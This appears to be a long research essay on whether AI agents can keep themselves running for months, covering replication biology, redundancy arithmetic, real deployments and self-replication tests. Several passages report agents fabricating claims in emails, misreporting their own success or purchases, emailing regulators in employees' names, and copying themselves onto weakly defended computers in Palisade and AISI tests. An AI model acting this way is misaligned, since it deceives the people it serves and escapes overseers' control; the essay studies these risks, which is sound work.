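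Zhao's own analysis, which compares repeated runs of the same task, gives evidence against a declining risk of failure during a run for the five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The older result is only weak evidence that agents get worse as they go, because it could also arise if human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

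### Evidence that would separate the two views

A fair comparison would put several models in the same harness and score each on coding and on upkeep. The harness has to stay fixed because it affects the results, as it did in the tests by Clark and colleagues. If the models ranked the same on both, and upkeep improved as fast as coding from one generation to the next, a single skill would be the simpler explanation. A model that ranked high on coding but repeatedly came near the bottom on upkeep would be evidence that upkeep is a separate skill.

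No published study appears to make this comparison over months of unattended running. The nearest results come from Fu and colleagues, who used incident repair to test whether coding ability carries over to other engineering work. GPT-6 Astra did best in their test and is also one of the models METR credits with week-long tasks in its update. This suggests that repair itself draws on the same skill as long coding tasks. The test didn't include months in which nothing was wrong, so it provides little evidence about alertness or restraint.

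OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working inside the company succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, 35% of those that involved launching it and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Success at one kind of work therefore seems a poor guide to success at another. But coding came last, the opposite of what the separate-skill view would predict, and the gap between monitoring and launching suggests that operations isn't a single skill either. The rates may not be directly comparable, because researchers chose which jobs to hand over and the tasks may have differed in length. Monitoring a run that a colleague has just started, with known measurements to follow, is also easier than finding a fault nobody has mentioned, as self-maintenance can require.

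Naam's figures show that benchmark results can carry over poorly to everyday work. From data published by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that agents inside those companies reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 and 16 minutes. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider can be up to ten times faster. If each repair had an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing 50 without a retry would be about one in 70,000. That estimate is too pessimistic for a repair like renaming a field, which is much simpler than most research work, but agents also do their upkeep in messy real systems.

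METR's newest tests include work that depends on judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the METR staff who scored them considered none useful. The models are improving, though: according to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Deciding whether an odd log entry needs repair is a much smaller judgement, but it is similarly hard to score automatically, which makes it harder to train.

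Each view probably describes part of the job. Writing a repair looks like ordinary coding, and scripts can do much of the monitoring. If a separate skill exists, it most likely lies in choosing what to monitor and leaving healthy parts alone. A useful experiment would plant a few silent faults during long periods of normal operation, then count both the faults an agent missed and the healthy parts it changed. The second count is essential because an agent could score perfectly on the first by rebuilding everything every day.

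## Copying errors and shared failures in groups of agents

An operator who doubts that one agent can make every repair could run several copies and replace each one that fails. This works only if new copies are accurate and the copies don't all fail at once. Biologists and engineers studied both conditions long before AI agents existed.

### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, calculated how much information a population can keep when copying is imperfect. Suppose a message has L units, such as the letters of a genome, and each unit has a probability μ of going wrong in each copy. The chance of a perfect copy is then (1 − μ)^L. Suppose also that the original message gets copied σ times as fast as the average faulty version, so σ is its selective advantage. The original survives only if it produces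 perfect copies faster than the faulty versions multiply, which requires

(1 − μ)^L > 1/σ

For small μ, taking logarithms turns this into a limit on length:

L < ln σ / μ

With σ = 10 and μ = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 2.303/0.0001, or about 23,000 units. In Eigen's equations, the share of the population that still carries the original settles at (σ(1 − μ)^L − 1)/(σ − 1) if nothing dies and errors never reverse.

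| Length in units | Chance of a perfect copy | Share still carrying the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 61% | 56% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 14% | 4% |
| 23,000 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | None |

Beyond this limit of 23,000 units, called the error threshold, the original disappears even though it multiplies ten times as fast as its rivals. Copying ten times more accurately raises the limit to 230,000 units, while a tenfold larger growth advantage only doubles it to 46,000.

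A larger population hardly helps, because the error threshold depends only weakly on population size and exists even in an infinite population (Wilke 2005, *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*). The predicted inverse relation between genome length and mutation rate also holds for RNA viruses, according to *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (2025).

The error threshold does not apply in every case. Most studies of it assume that one message is best and that all others are equally poor but can still be copied. Wilke cites a proof that no threshold exists if some variants are lethal, because dead variants can't crowd out the original. Too many lethal errors can still wipe out the population, and *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) treats this as a separate threshold. Among agents, a copy that won't start is like a lethal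 variant, and an operator can replace it. A copy that runs normally but gives customers wrong answers is closer to the variants in Eigen's model.

### Proofreading, repair and Muller's ratchet

Cells can maintain long genomes because they correct errors. An enzyme that copies DNA can remove a mismatched letter it has just added, a step called proofreading. DNA also has two matching strands, so repair enzymes can later use the intact strand to correct a damaged one. Eigen expected longer genomes to need such checking, and noted early signs that a well-known DNA-copying enzyme mainly did repairs. If proofreading caught 99 errors in 100, the limit in the example would rise from 23,000 units to 2.3 million.

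*Hypercycle* describes a circular problem that early life faced, called Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying needs complex machinery, but the instructions for that machinery make the genome longer, and a longer genome needs more accurate copying. Software avoids this problem because a short program can check a file of any length.

A population that copies accurately enough to stay below the threshold can still decay slowly through Muller's ratchet, an idea about asexual organisms that *Absorbing phenomena and escaping time for Muller's ratchet in adaptive landscape* dates to 1964. At any time, a few individuals carry the fewest harmful mutations. If by chance none of them leaves an equally clean descendant, that class is lost, which is one click of the ratchet. The class almost never returns, because later mutations almost never reverse earlier ones. If each individual leaves one clean successor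 on average, with the number varying at random, a class of five has a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of vanishing in one generation, and a class of one has a probability of 37%.

Unlike the error threshold, the ratchet slows as the population grows. Sexual reproduction counters it by combining genes from two parents, which can produce offspring with fewer harmful mutations than either parent.

The evidence from nature is mixed. *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* cites several experiments that observed the process, and *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* notes that the known asexual vertebrates appear to be recent, as expected if such lines die out. But *No evidence for accumulation of deleterious mutations and fitness degradation* (Kočí, Röslein and colleagues, 2020) found no such decay in fish hybrids that reproduce by cloning.

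A group of agents can avoid the ratchet if its operator keeps the original files, because the operator can then restore the clean version at any time. The operator can also combine good notes from one copy with working settings from another, much as sex recombines genes.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers approached the same problem from the other side, by asking how many copies a machine needs to work despite errors. The mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, assumed that every part gives a wrong output with probability ε, independently of all the others. His basic remedy was to feed the same data to three identical machines and take the majority answer. If each machine is wrong with probability η, and the part that counts the votes fails with probability ε, the combined error is

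ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeated voting, too, holds the error at a stable level only if ε is below 1/6. When ε is 8%, that level is about 10%. At 1/6 or above, the error climbs towards one half, which is no better than a coin toss. The result is also never more reliable than the last part to handle it.

Applying the method to a whole machine is far more demanding. Von Neumann's general construction needed ε below 0.73% and roughly tripled the number of parts for every step in the calculation, so a calculation of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. A second method carried each signal on a bundle of lines. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and an ε of 0.5% would need 14,000 copies of each line to average eight hours between errors. Using 25% more copies would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

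Such large gains depend on the parts failing independently. Von Neumann assumed this for simplicity, but wrote that assuming dependent failures would be "a good deal more realistic". He also warned that a circuit whose output feeds back into its input can store a mistake and keep repeating it. An agent does the same when it reloads a false note.

A shop could have three agents read the courier's tracking page and take the majority answer. If each agent independently misreads the page 5% of the time, and the vote itself adds no errors, the error rate falls to 0.7%. If all three run on the same model and misread the same pages, the rate stays at 5%. If about half of the misreadings are shared, the rate is about 2.7%.

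### What changes when an agent is copied

Copying a model's weights doesn't produce the errors Eigen described, because the copying program can check its work. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes, or 800 billion bits, and the equipment gets one bit in 100 billion wrong. An unchecked copy would contain eight errors on average, and only one copy in 3,000 would be perfect. With a σ of 10, that error rate is well past the error threshold. But a program can split the file into 100,000 pieces, compare each piece's hash with the original's, and resend the pieces that don't match, which would be about eight. With a 256-bit hash, a random error goes undetected about once in 10⁷⁷ cases.

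The thousandth copy of the weights is the same as the first, and so is the thousandth copy of a harness that comes from a checked image. Stored files can still decay, and Gács (1986) observes that in computing generally, stored information needs active maintenance. An operator can fully repair this kind of fault by rechecking the files' hashes now and then and replacing any damaged file with a copy from another machine.

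An agent's notes, settings and instructions change because the agent edits them between copies. Comparing hashes doesn't catch a false note, because an exact copy of the note has the same hash as the original.

The damage depends on which version the operator copies. If the shopkeeper opens ten more shops and copies every new agent from the same tested master, an error in one shop stays there, but if each agent is copied from the latest one, it inherits all the earlier mistakes. In tests by Tayebati and colleagues, a third of the new rules that fixed the problem they were written for did damage elsewhere. As a rough estimate, if each agent in a chain of copies adds one such rule without a wider test, the chance that the tenth is free of damage is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%.

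One drawback of copying from a master is that the master goes out of date. It won't contain the courier's new field name or last month's settings change unless someone adds them, and each addition needs the same testing as any other repair.

### Selection that nobody guarantees

In Eigen's model, better versions multiply faster without being selected by anyone. Agents multiply only when a person or program copies them, and that person or program may lack a measure of which ones work best. If good and bad versions are equally likely to be copied, σ is 1, so ln σ and the maximum length are both zero. Any steady rate of damage then eventually removes every unarchived clean version.

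With a one-third chance of damage at each generation, clean versions survive only if they are copied more than 1.5 times as often as damaged ones, so that σ(2/3) exceeds 1. A reliable test could easily provide that advantage, but an agent's own report of its success might not, because such reports were unreliable in the pilot by Park and Choi. A group that copied whichever agent reported the best results could favour the ones that exaggerate most, which would put σ below 1.

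Edits made by a language model may also vary less than random copying errors. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model repeatedly made small changes to a program, in 150 chains of 300 edits, using 50 different prompts. The median chain produced only about ten program structures, far fewer than a traditional method that replaces random pieces of code. These were small test programs, so real agents may vary more. But if the result carries over, copies that edit themselves separately will often arrive at the same version, including the same mistake. They would lose less information than Eigen's randomly scattered variants, but would also provide less protection against a shared fault.

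### Faults that spread between agents

Agents that work together can also pass faults to agents that aren't copies of them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* treats this as an epidemic with three processes. An agent first adopts a forbidden shortcut by accident. Other agents then see it in messages or shared files and continue it, and some later notice and stop. The paper's hypothesis is that an agent may rarely invent a harmful shortcut but readily follow one that arrives as another agent's established plan.

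Standard epidemic arithmetic applies to faults that spread between agents. If each affected agent passes the fault to R others on average before it recovers, one original case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, provided R is below 1. That is two agents when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the fault can reach most of the group. A larger connected group has more places where a fault can start and more agents it can reach. The AI Village's imaginary list of 93 contacts spread in much this way.

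### Faults that copies share

Even agents that never communicate can fail together, because they depend on the same things. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables many copies at once. A provider might retire the model they all use, or a shared library might release a broken version. An expired payment card can stop every agent on the same account.

In the survival formula from the first section, the rate of fatal faults is λ(1 − c), where λ is the fault rate and c the repair coverage. That rate has two parts:

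λ(1 − c) = f + g

If working copies quickly replace lost ones, a group of copies survives most independent faults, which stop one copy each. A common-cause fault stops every copy, so if such faults occur at rate g, the group's mean survival time can't exceed 1/g, however many copies there are.

If one fault arrives each week and repair coverage is 90%, a single agent survives 10 weeks on average. The next table is based on an average time of one day to replace a lost copy.

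| Copies | All fatal faults independent | One fatal fault in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 365 weeks (7 years) | 82 weeks |
| 3 | About 17,000 weeks (330 years) | Just under 100 weeks |
| Any larger number | Longer still | At most 100 weeks |

When one fault in ten is shared, a third copy adds very little and a fourth adds almost nothing. Halving the rate of shared faults would double the limit to 200 weeks.

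One in ten is probably too optimistic for agents with good automatic restarts. The transient faults that restarting clears tend to hit one copy at a time. The remaining faults come mostly from an outdated specification, which affects every copy that runs from it. The earlier estimate for restarts had 0.109 fatal faults a week, 0.1 of which restarting can't fix. If all of those are shared, adding copies raises mean survival from 9.2 weeks to at most 10.

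That is the extreme case, since a false note or a full disk also survives a restart but may affect only one copy. Using copies can also create shared faults. If three agents answer the same mailbox, they need a common list of who is handling which message, or a customer will get three replies. When that list fails, all three agents stop.

### Diversity and the upkeep it adds

The usual remedy is diversity, which means running versions that depend on different things, such as models from two providers or harnesses with different libraries. An event can then disable every version only if it affects something they still share. The shop's versions would all still depend on the courier, the mailbox and the shopkeeper's bank.

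Suppose each version has 0.1 shared faults a week. One in five, such as the courier's renamed field, hits every version at once, and the rest hit only one. The table assumes enough copies of each version that independent faults don't matter. The last column is the number of faults a year while all versions are running.

| Arrangement | Mean survival | Faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 10 weeks | 5 |
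| Two versions, no repair between them | 14 weeks | 9 |
| Two versions, a working one repairs the other in a week on average | 33 weeks | 9 |
| Three versions, with the same repair | 45 weeks | 14 |

Diversity alone adds only about four weeks to an agent's life, because each version still stops at its first serious fault. Most of the gain comes from having a working copy available to repair the others. For example, when a provider's new model rejects an old setting, an agent that uses another provider can delete that setting.

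Keeping different versions nearly doubles the number of faults to deal with. Each version has its own prompts, tests, accounts and bills, and a repair to one may not work for another. A version that rarely does real work can also break without anyone noticing, as an unused Dockerfile can, so the operator has to run it regularly to check it.

Different models may also fail on the same problems. In the upgrade tests by Luo and colleagues, all ten combinations of model and harness failed on the same 65 of the 203 tasks. Even if each combination had solved only 30% of the tasks, with independent failures, all ten would have failed on about six. Some upgrades are harder than others, which is enough to explain much of the overlap. Whatever the reason, the overlap limits how often one agent can repair what another can't.

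## The human work behind long-running agents

A group of different agents outlasts a single one mainly because a working agent can repair the others. In publicly described long-running deployments, however, a person has usually made the repairs. Operators often call these agents autonomous, but the deployments differ widely in who opens the accounts, pays the bills, restarts the agent, repairs it, upgrades its model and approves its actions.

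### The AI Village

The AI Village has run every weekday since 1 April 2025 and now runs for four hours a day, according to Binksmith. That is 20 of the 168 hours in a week, so a year at that schedule is about 43 days of continuous running.

The Village's staff give each new agent a Linux computer, a Google Workspace account and a GitHub account. Agents can open some other accounts themselves, and a few have joined Twitter and Substack by signing in with Google. Staff maintain the harness, pay about $10,000 a month, and add an agent whenever a leading provider releases a new model. When a company shuts a model down, the agent that ran on it leaves the Village, so the Village offers little evidence on whether an agent can keep working through a change of model. An agent on a rented model has to make such a change every year or so.

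In a typical week, staff set a goal and then send one to four steering messages. They write when agents have badly misread the goal, when the harness has confused them, or when the Village has to pause for a technical repair. With 15 agents each running 20 hours a week, that is one message per 75 to 300 agent-hours, or 3 to 12 days of continuous running. At that rate, an agent running continuously for half a year would need roughly 15 to 60 messages. This may overstate the upkeep agents need, because some messages correct their priorities rather than faults. It may also understate it, because staff can repair the harness without sending a message during the 148 hours a week when no agent is running.

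For the first few months, anyone watching could write in the agents' chat. Viewers helped stuck agents get moving again, sent them on random errands and sometimes tricked them. Tekofsky reports that after closing the chat to viewers, staff stepped in only to set goals, or when agents seemed to give up or hit technical problems they couldn't solve. Staff also removed Grok 4, which couldn't work out how to call the harness's tools, and o3, which kept spreading made-up information.

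Agents now need staff approval before they contact a stranger. Staff added this rule after seeing agents overestimate how useful their messages would be to recipients. In late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about charity partnerships or how many people used their games. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist.

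### Project Vend and the shops that followed

In the spring of 2025, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Employees of Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the fridge when Claudius asked. According to Anthropic, they also posed as its wholesaler without telling it, and its email tool could not send real email.

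Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which staff moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a tool for setting reminders. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before replying to a request. Losses became rare, and the business spread to New York and London, where other employees stocked the shelves. But Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support".

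Some of that support was physical, and some involved getting the agents out of trouble. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later when an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Another time, Claudius announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Staff also found that the two agents had sometimes spent the whole night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", and eventually stopped this by changing the prompts. A supervisor program that restarts crashed agents would not have helped, because none of these incidents was a crash.

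Andon Labs went on to open real shops. Andon Market in San Francisco has a three-year lease and a $100,000 budget, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the two full-time workers Luna hired are formally employees of Andon Labs.

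A café in Stockholm followed in April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed the lease. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Mona did more of its own set-up than any other agent described here. Andon Labs had told Mona to ask for new tools if it needed them, so some engineering work remained with people.

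Human baristas make the coffee and catch some of Mona's mistakes. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of two bad orders. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees.

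### Agents that one person looks after

Unlike shops, software projects don't need people for physical work. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes agents that maintain eight of his software projects. A timer on a small Mac starts a session five times a day, or about 750 sessions over five months if none failed to start. The main agent first looks for projects whose automated tests are failing, then for proposed changes that fail their tests, and takes on new features later. It gives each task to another agent with a fresh copy of the code, and a separate model reviews the result without seeing the reasoning behind it.

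Nothing becomes part of a project until Holloran accepts it. The agents have their own GitHub account, which can propose changes but can't accept them. In one session in November they proposed 36 changes, and he accepted 33 within a few hours. Holloran doesn't say how much time he spends on reviews, but at five minutes per change, reviewing all 36 would take three hours.

He also makes the decisions and changes the settings that only he can. The agents write their questions to a file and assign him any task that is waiting for him. The problems he lists include logins that failed without any error, failed sessions that reported success, and a month's allowance of testing time that ran out in 11 days after he made the projects private. The main agent wrote 98 notes about things that broke, some of which correct earlier notes.

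ColonistOne, an agent running on a Claude Opus model, depends on its operator much more directly. Jack Parnell, a software developer in England, set it up in February 2026 to promote his social network for AI agents. He gave it a GitHub account and an email address, and it sent 2,150 emails between June and September without his approving each one. He pays $80 to $100 a month for it. Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* quotes the agent as saying "Without him, I don't run", because its sessions begin only when he starts them.

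Parnell said ColonistOne could end if Anthropic stopped serving him or if the disk that holds its memory failed. During the interview he reminded himself to make another backup, so the agent's protection against disk failure depends on him remembering. Its harness can handle one kind of fault without human help, by switching to an older model when the main model refuses a request. The older model took about 4% of the logged steps between late July and late September.

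A timer doesn't guarantee that an agent runs steadily either. *My AI Agent Finally Made Money* (agenthustler, 2026) describes a Claude agent on a small rented server that woke every two hours to try to earn money. It took more than 200 runs over 41 days to earn its first $6.74. The two-hour schedule would have produced 492 runs, so either the schedule changed or the agent was stopped for much of that period.

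OpenClaw agents that run around the clock also need watching. Goldman spent a week reporting on them and on Claude Code agents for Fortune, and in *The messy reality of running AI agents* compared them to a toddler who needs supervision or, at best, a junior intern.

### Businesses that agents run alone

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an agent called Tally, which had 60 days to earn $10,000 with a budget of $100. Its owner opened the accounts, including bank-related ones that the site says an AI legally can't open, handed over a prepaid card and stepped back. A schedule starts the agent a few times a day, and its only memory between sessions is a set of text files. By the end of the second day, Tally had attracted 24 visitors and earned nothing. It had also found two errors in the 218 lines of its memory and noted that a session that dies can't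 report its own failure. No outside report of the final result seems to exist, so the case mainly shows how much a person has to do before such a run can start.

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* gives a detailed record of faults from a 24-hour experiment in which an agent called Saul was told to grow a working iPhone app. Staff gave it a Mac, a bank account with $250, a $100 virtual card, an email address and unlimited tokens. Saul gained five users and no revenue, and its balance fell by $99.50.

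Saul met at least three faults in its own stack that day:

- The Chrome browser used up all the computer's memory and froze the agent for three hours. Saul never noticed, and the operating system eventually restarted.
- Its login to one card service expired. Saul logged in again with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet.
- The other card service's system for issuing cards was broken, which Bottleneck Labs had not adequately tested beforehand.

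Three faults in a day is far more than the one a week in the survival formula's example. Saul was using new services on a new machine, so this rate probably doesn't show how often a settled agent that does the same things every day would hit faults. But only a clean restart cleared any of the three, and Saul didn't trigger it.

Saul also found human help that its operators hadn't planned. A bot check stopped it from posting on a patients' forum, so it emailed the forum's founder, who agreed to post on its behalf.

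Users pay for much of the agents' upkeep at iLands, a platform where people create agents that can sell services. An agent goes dormant when it runs out of tokens, and users buy about 80% of the tokens, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a *Nature* article, so the agents could have earned at most about a fifth. The platform launched in July 2026 and listed more than 81,000 active agents by late September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026), which means few of them can have been running for more than two months.

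### Who did the work

The table covers the seven best-documented cases. "Unclear" marks a job that the published descriptions don't settle.

| Deployment | Opened accounts | Paid | Restarted | Repaired | Upgraded the model | Approved actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Staff; agents opened some | Staff | Schedule, and staff after a pause | Staff, for the harness | Nobody; staff add new agents instead | Staff, for first contact with strangers |
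| Project Vend | Staff | Staff; agent could not pay | Unclear | Staff | Staff, twice | Staff, for purchases |
| Andon Labs' shop and café | Andon Labs; agent arranged some contracts | Andon Labs | Unclear | Workers corrected orders; software unclear | Unclear | Nobody routinely, according to Andon Labs |
| Holloran's agents | Holloran | Holloran | Timer | Agents, for project code; Holloran, for settings | Unclear | Holloran, for every change |
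| ColonistOne | Parnell | Parnell | Parnell, every session | Unclear; Parnell makes backups | Unclear | Nobody, for emails |
| Running Unattended | Owner | Owner, by prepaid card | Schedule | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody; the card limits spending |
| Bottleneck Labs' Saul | Staff | Staff | Operating system, once | Nobody | Not needed in 24 hours | Nobody |

Almost every operator opened the first accounts and supplied the money. Software has taken over restarting more fully than any other job, which fits the long history of process supervisors and timers. Repairs vary most between deployments.

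### Which help shows a lack of ability

Some of this help made up for things the agents could not do, and some served the operators. Only help an agent needed is evidence about its capability. One way to identify that help is to ask what would have happened without it.

Without its staff, Claudius would probably have made an illegal contract and taken orders from the wrong chief executive. Saul would have lost its three hours however long the experiment ran, and the expired login would have blocked its card indefinitely. Village agents that had given up might have stayed idle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro might have kept believing it was trapped. These cases are evidence of weak judgement or failure to notice a fault. The Project Vend evidence deserves less weight, though, because many customers were Anthropic employees deliberately trying to mislead the agents, which would happen less often in an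 ordinary shop.

Agents also need some help for reasons that have little to do with ability. Banks open accounts for people and companies, a shop needs a leaseholder and an employer, and somebody has to put cans on the shelf. A better model would still need this help, and going without it can stop an unattended agent as completely as a lack of skill can.

Approvals mostly serve safety. Anthropic didn't let Claudius make payments, so that a person would check every purchase. Holloran's rule that every change needs his approval protects his projects, and the prepaid card caps what Tally can lose. Having such rules doesn't mean the agents would have failed without them, but the rules can hide that an agent would have failed. Three of the 36 changes proposed in Holloran's November session were still not accepted after a few hours. They may have been faulty, or he may not have reviewed them yet,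 so the count doesn't show how his projects would have done without him.

Project Vend tried handing some approvals to an agent that acted as Claudius's chief executive. This agent refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic attributed this to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots.

The Village runs only four hours a day because of cost. Tekofsky reports that extra funding allowed it to go from two hours to four, and Binksmith would like to reach 24. The limit therefore doesn't mean that the agents break down after four hours, but nobody has seen how they would do over a full week of continuous running.

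Other help was for the experimenters' convenience. Andon Labs acted as Claudius's wholesaler because that made the first experiment simpler, and Village staff set weekly goals because they want to observe many kinds of work. Parnell's manual starts of ColonistOne may be another example, since a timer like Holloran's could replace them.

### From 2025 to 2026

People steered agents less from moment to moment in 2026 than in 2025. The Village went from an open chat, where viewers could help at any time, to a few messages a week. It also grew from 4 agents running two hours a day to more than 15 running four hours, or from 40 agent-hours a week to about 300. Tekofsky concluded that the agents needed less and less help over 2025. Andon Labs went from restocking a fridge for one agent to letting agents run a shop and a café and manage the workers there.

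Other kinds of human work grew. The Village began requiring human approval before its agents contact strangers. Andon Market has two full-time staff, while the first Project Vend shop needed only occasional visits. Holloran's agents produce so many changes that reviewing them has become a job in itself. An operator can therefore spend less time on each task but more time overall, because the agents take on more tasks.

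Less steering also made some results worse. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares two fundraising campaigns. In 2025, with people in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. The 2026 agents were far more capable but raised only $510. The organisers attribute this mainly to fewer people following along, since viewers had been the main donors in 2025. The 2026 agents lacked an audience rather than upkeep, so the drop doesn't mean that newer agents maintain themselves less well.

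It is hard to say how much of the change came from better models, because operators improved their harnesses, instructions and procedures at the same time. Project Vend, for example, changed its model, tools and instructions together. Village staff ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, alongside the copy in the Village's own harness, and noticed no major difference over four months. This suggests a well-made general harness does about as well as one the Village's staff keep adjusting, though Anthropic's engineers maintain Claude Code too.

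Recent agents still make the kinds of mistakes earlier agents made. In 2026 an Andon Labs agent called Vendo, which was buying supplies for a Fortune conference, lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before. Lichtenberg reports that the goods arrived just in time. Claudius had made a similar error a year earlier, when it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

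### Why published accounts undercount the work

Much of the undercounting comes from how operators define autonomy. Andon Labs describes its aim as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" in Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, which also lists a team of ten. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the shops have no human decision-makers. That definition leaves out the workers who serve customers and correct orders, and the engineers who build the agents' tools.

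Accounts of long-running agents also leave out routine human work. Petersson recalled that after six months the vending machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, but at about that time Anthropic was still reporting a great deal of human support. Both descriptions may be accurate, because people stop mentioning work they do every week.

An agent's own account is a poor substitute, since the agent may not know who is working behind it. *On Running a Real Business*, published in Luna's name on Andon Market's website, names the shop's two employees and claims that no engineers are "pulling levers behind a curtain" there. Claudius could have written the same in 2025, when it did not know that its wholesaler was Andon Labs. Records can also disappear. ColonistOne's session logs are deleted after 30 days, so the agent could not check why it had stopped sending emails in September.

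The work people do before a run starts is rarely counted. Bottleneck Labs built and tested a harness, opened accounts and supplied a finished app before its 24-hour run began. Help from outsiders, such as the forum founder who posted for Saul, is also easy to miss. None of the descriptions includes the work of engineers at model providers, who keep the models running and update tools such as Claude Code.

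Operators may also have reasons to play down their part. Running Unattended sells a $39 guide to running an agent in the same way, and Andon Labs has investors to impress. People who abandon an agent after a week are less likely to write about it than those whose agents last for months, so published cases probably make upkeep look easier than it is. Some apparently autonomous behaviour is actually the work of people. Futurism's *Philosopher Studying AI Consciousness Startled When AI Agent Emails Him* reports that a flaw in the code of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, let people control supposedly independent agents.

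Human intervention can also make an agent look less self-sufficient than it is, because an operator who steps in early may fix something the agent would have sorted out alone. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius spent about a day claiming to be a human in a blue blazer, then returned to normal without anyone changing its software.

A log of every human action would resolve most of these doubts if it recorded how long each action took and whether the agent could have continued without it. The Village comes closest to having such a log, because it has released more than a year of agent transcripts to researchers, and staff send their steering messages in the same chat. Repairs that staff make to the harness outside running hours probably don't appear there.

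## What replication tests measure, and why they miss months of operation

In real deployments, nobody controls which faults occur or records all the help people give. Laboratory tests offer that control. The best-known tests of agents operating outside human control are replication tests, which check whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself. These tests usually end once the copy is running, so they give little evidence about whether it would still be running six months later.

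### What the tests require and what agents achieve

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, separately tests whether models can obtain a model's weights, obtain computing power, copy an agent onto a machine and keep access to that machine. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of its 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto a machine and keeping their access to it.

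Success rates on separate steps also overstate success on the whole sequence. If an agent had to complete four stages in a row, with a 60% chance at each, it would finish about 13% of the time.

In May 2026, the security research group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by telling agents to copy themselves onto other computers, which the researchers had deliberately left weakly defended. An attempt succeeded if the copy could answer requests. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Agents can't access the weights of commercial models, so the agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models installed an open model instead. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that an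 agent running on the open model Qwen 3.6 needed about 50 minutes per successful copy.

Palisade also built a simulator, in which one agent grew to 13,000 copies within twelve hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit because it assumes an endless supply of weakly defended machines. Twelve hours is also too short for upkeep to matter, since only about 7% of copies would fail in that time even if each averaged one fault a week and none were repaired.

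Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 agents without telling them to replicate. Each agent ran as a service on a Kubernetes cluster and had ten trials in each of two situations. In one, the simulated load on the service rose and the agent had to bring it back to normal. Starting more copies is an ordinary way to do this. A trial counted as complete if the agent ran at least three copies and confirmed that the load had returned to normal, and 18 of the 21 agents completed at least one of these trials.

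In the other situation, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and the agent was told to keep the service available. To succeed, it needed at least three copies in a separate installation. Again 18 agents made at least one copy, but only seven completed the task at least once.

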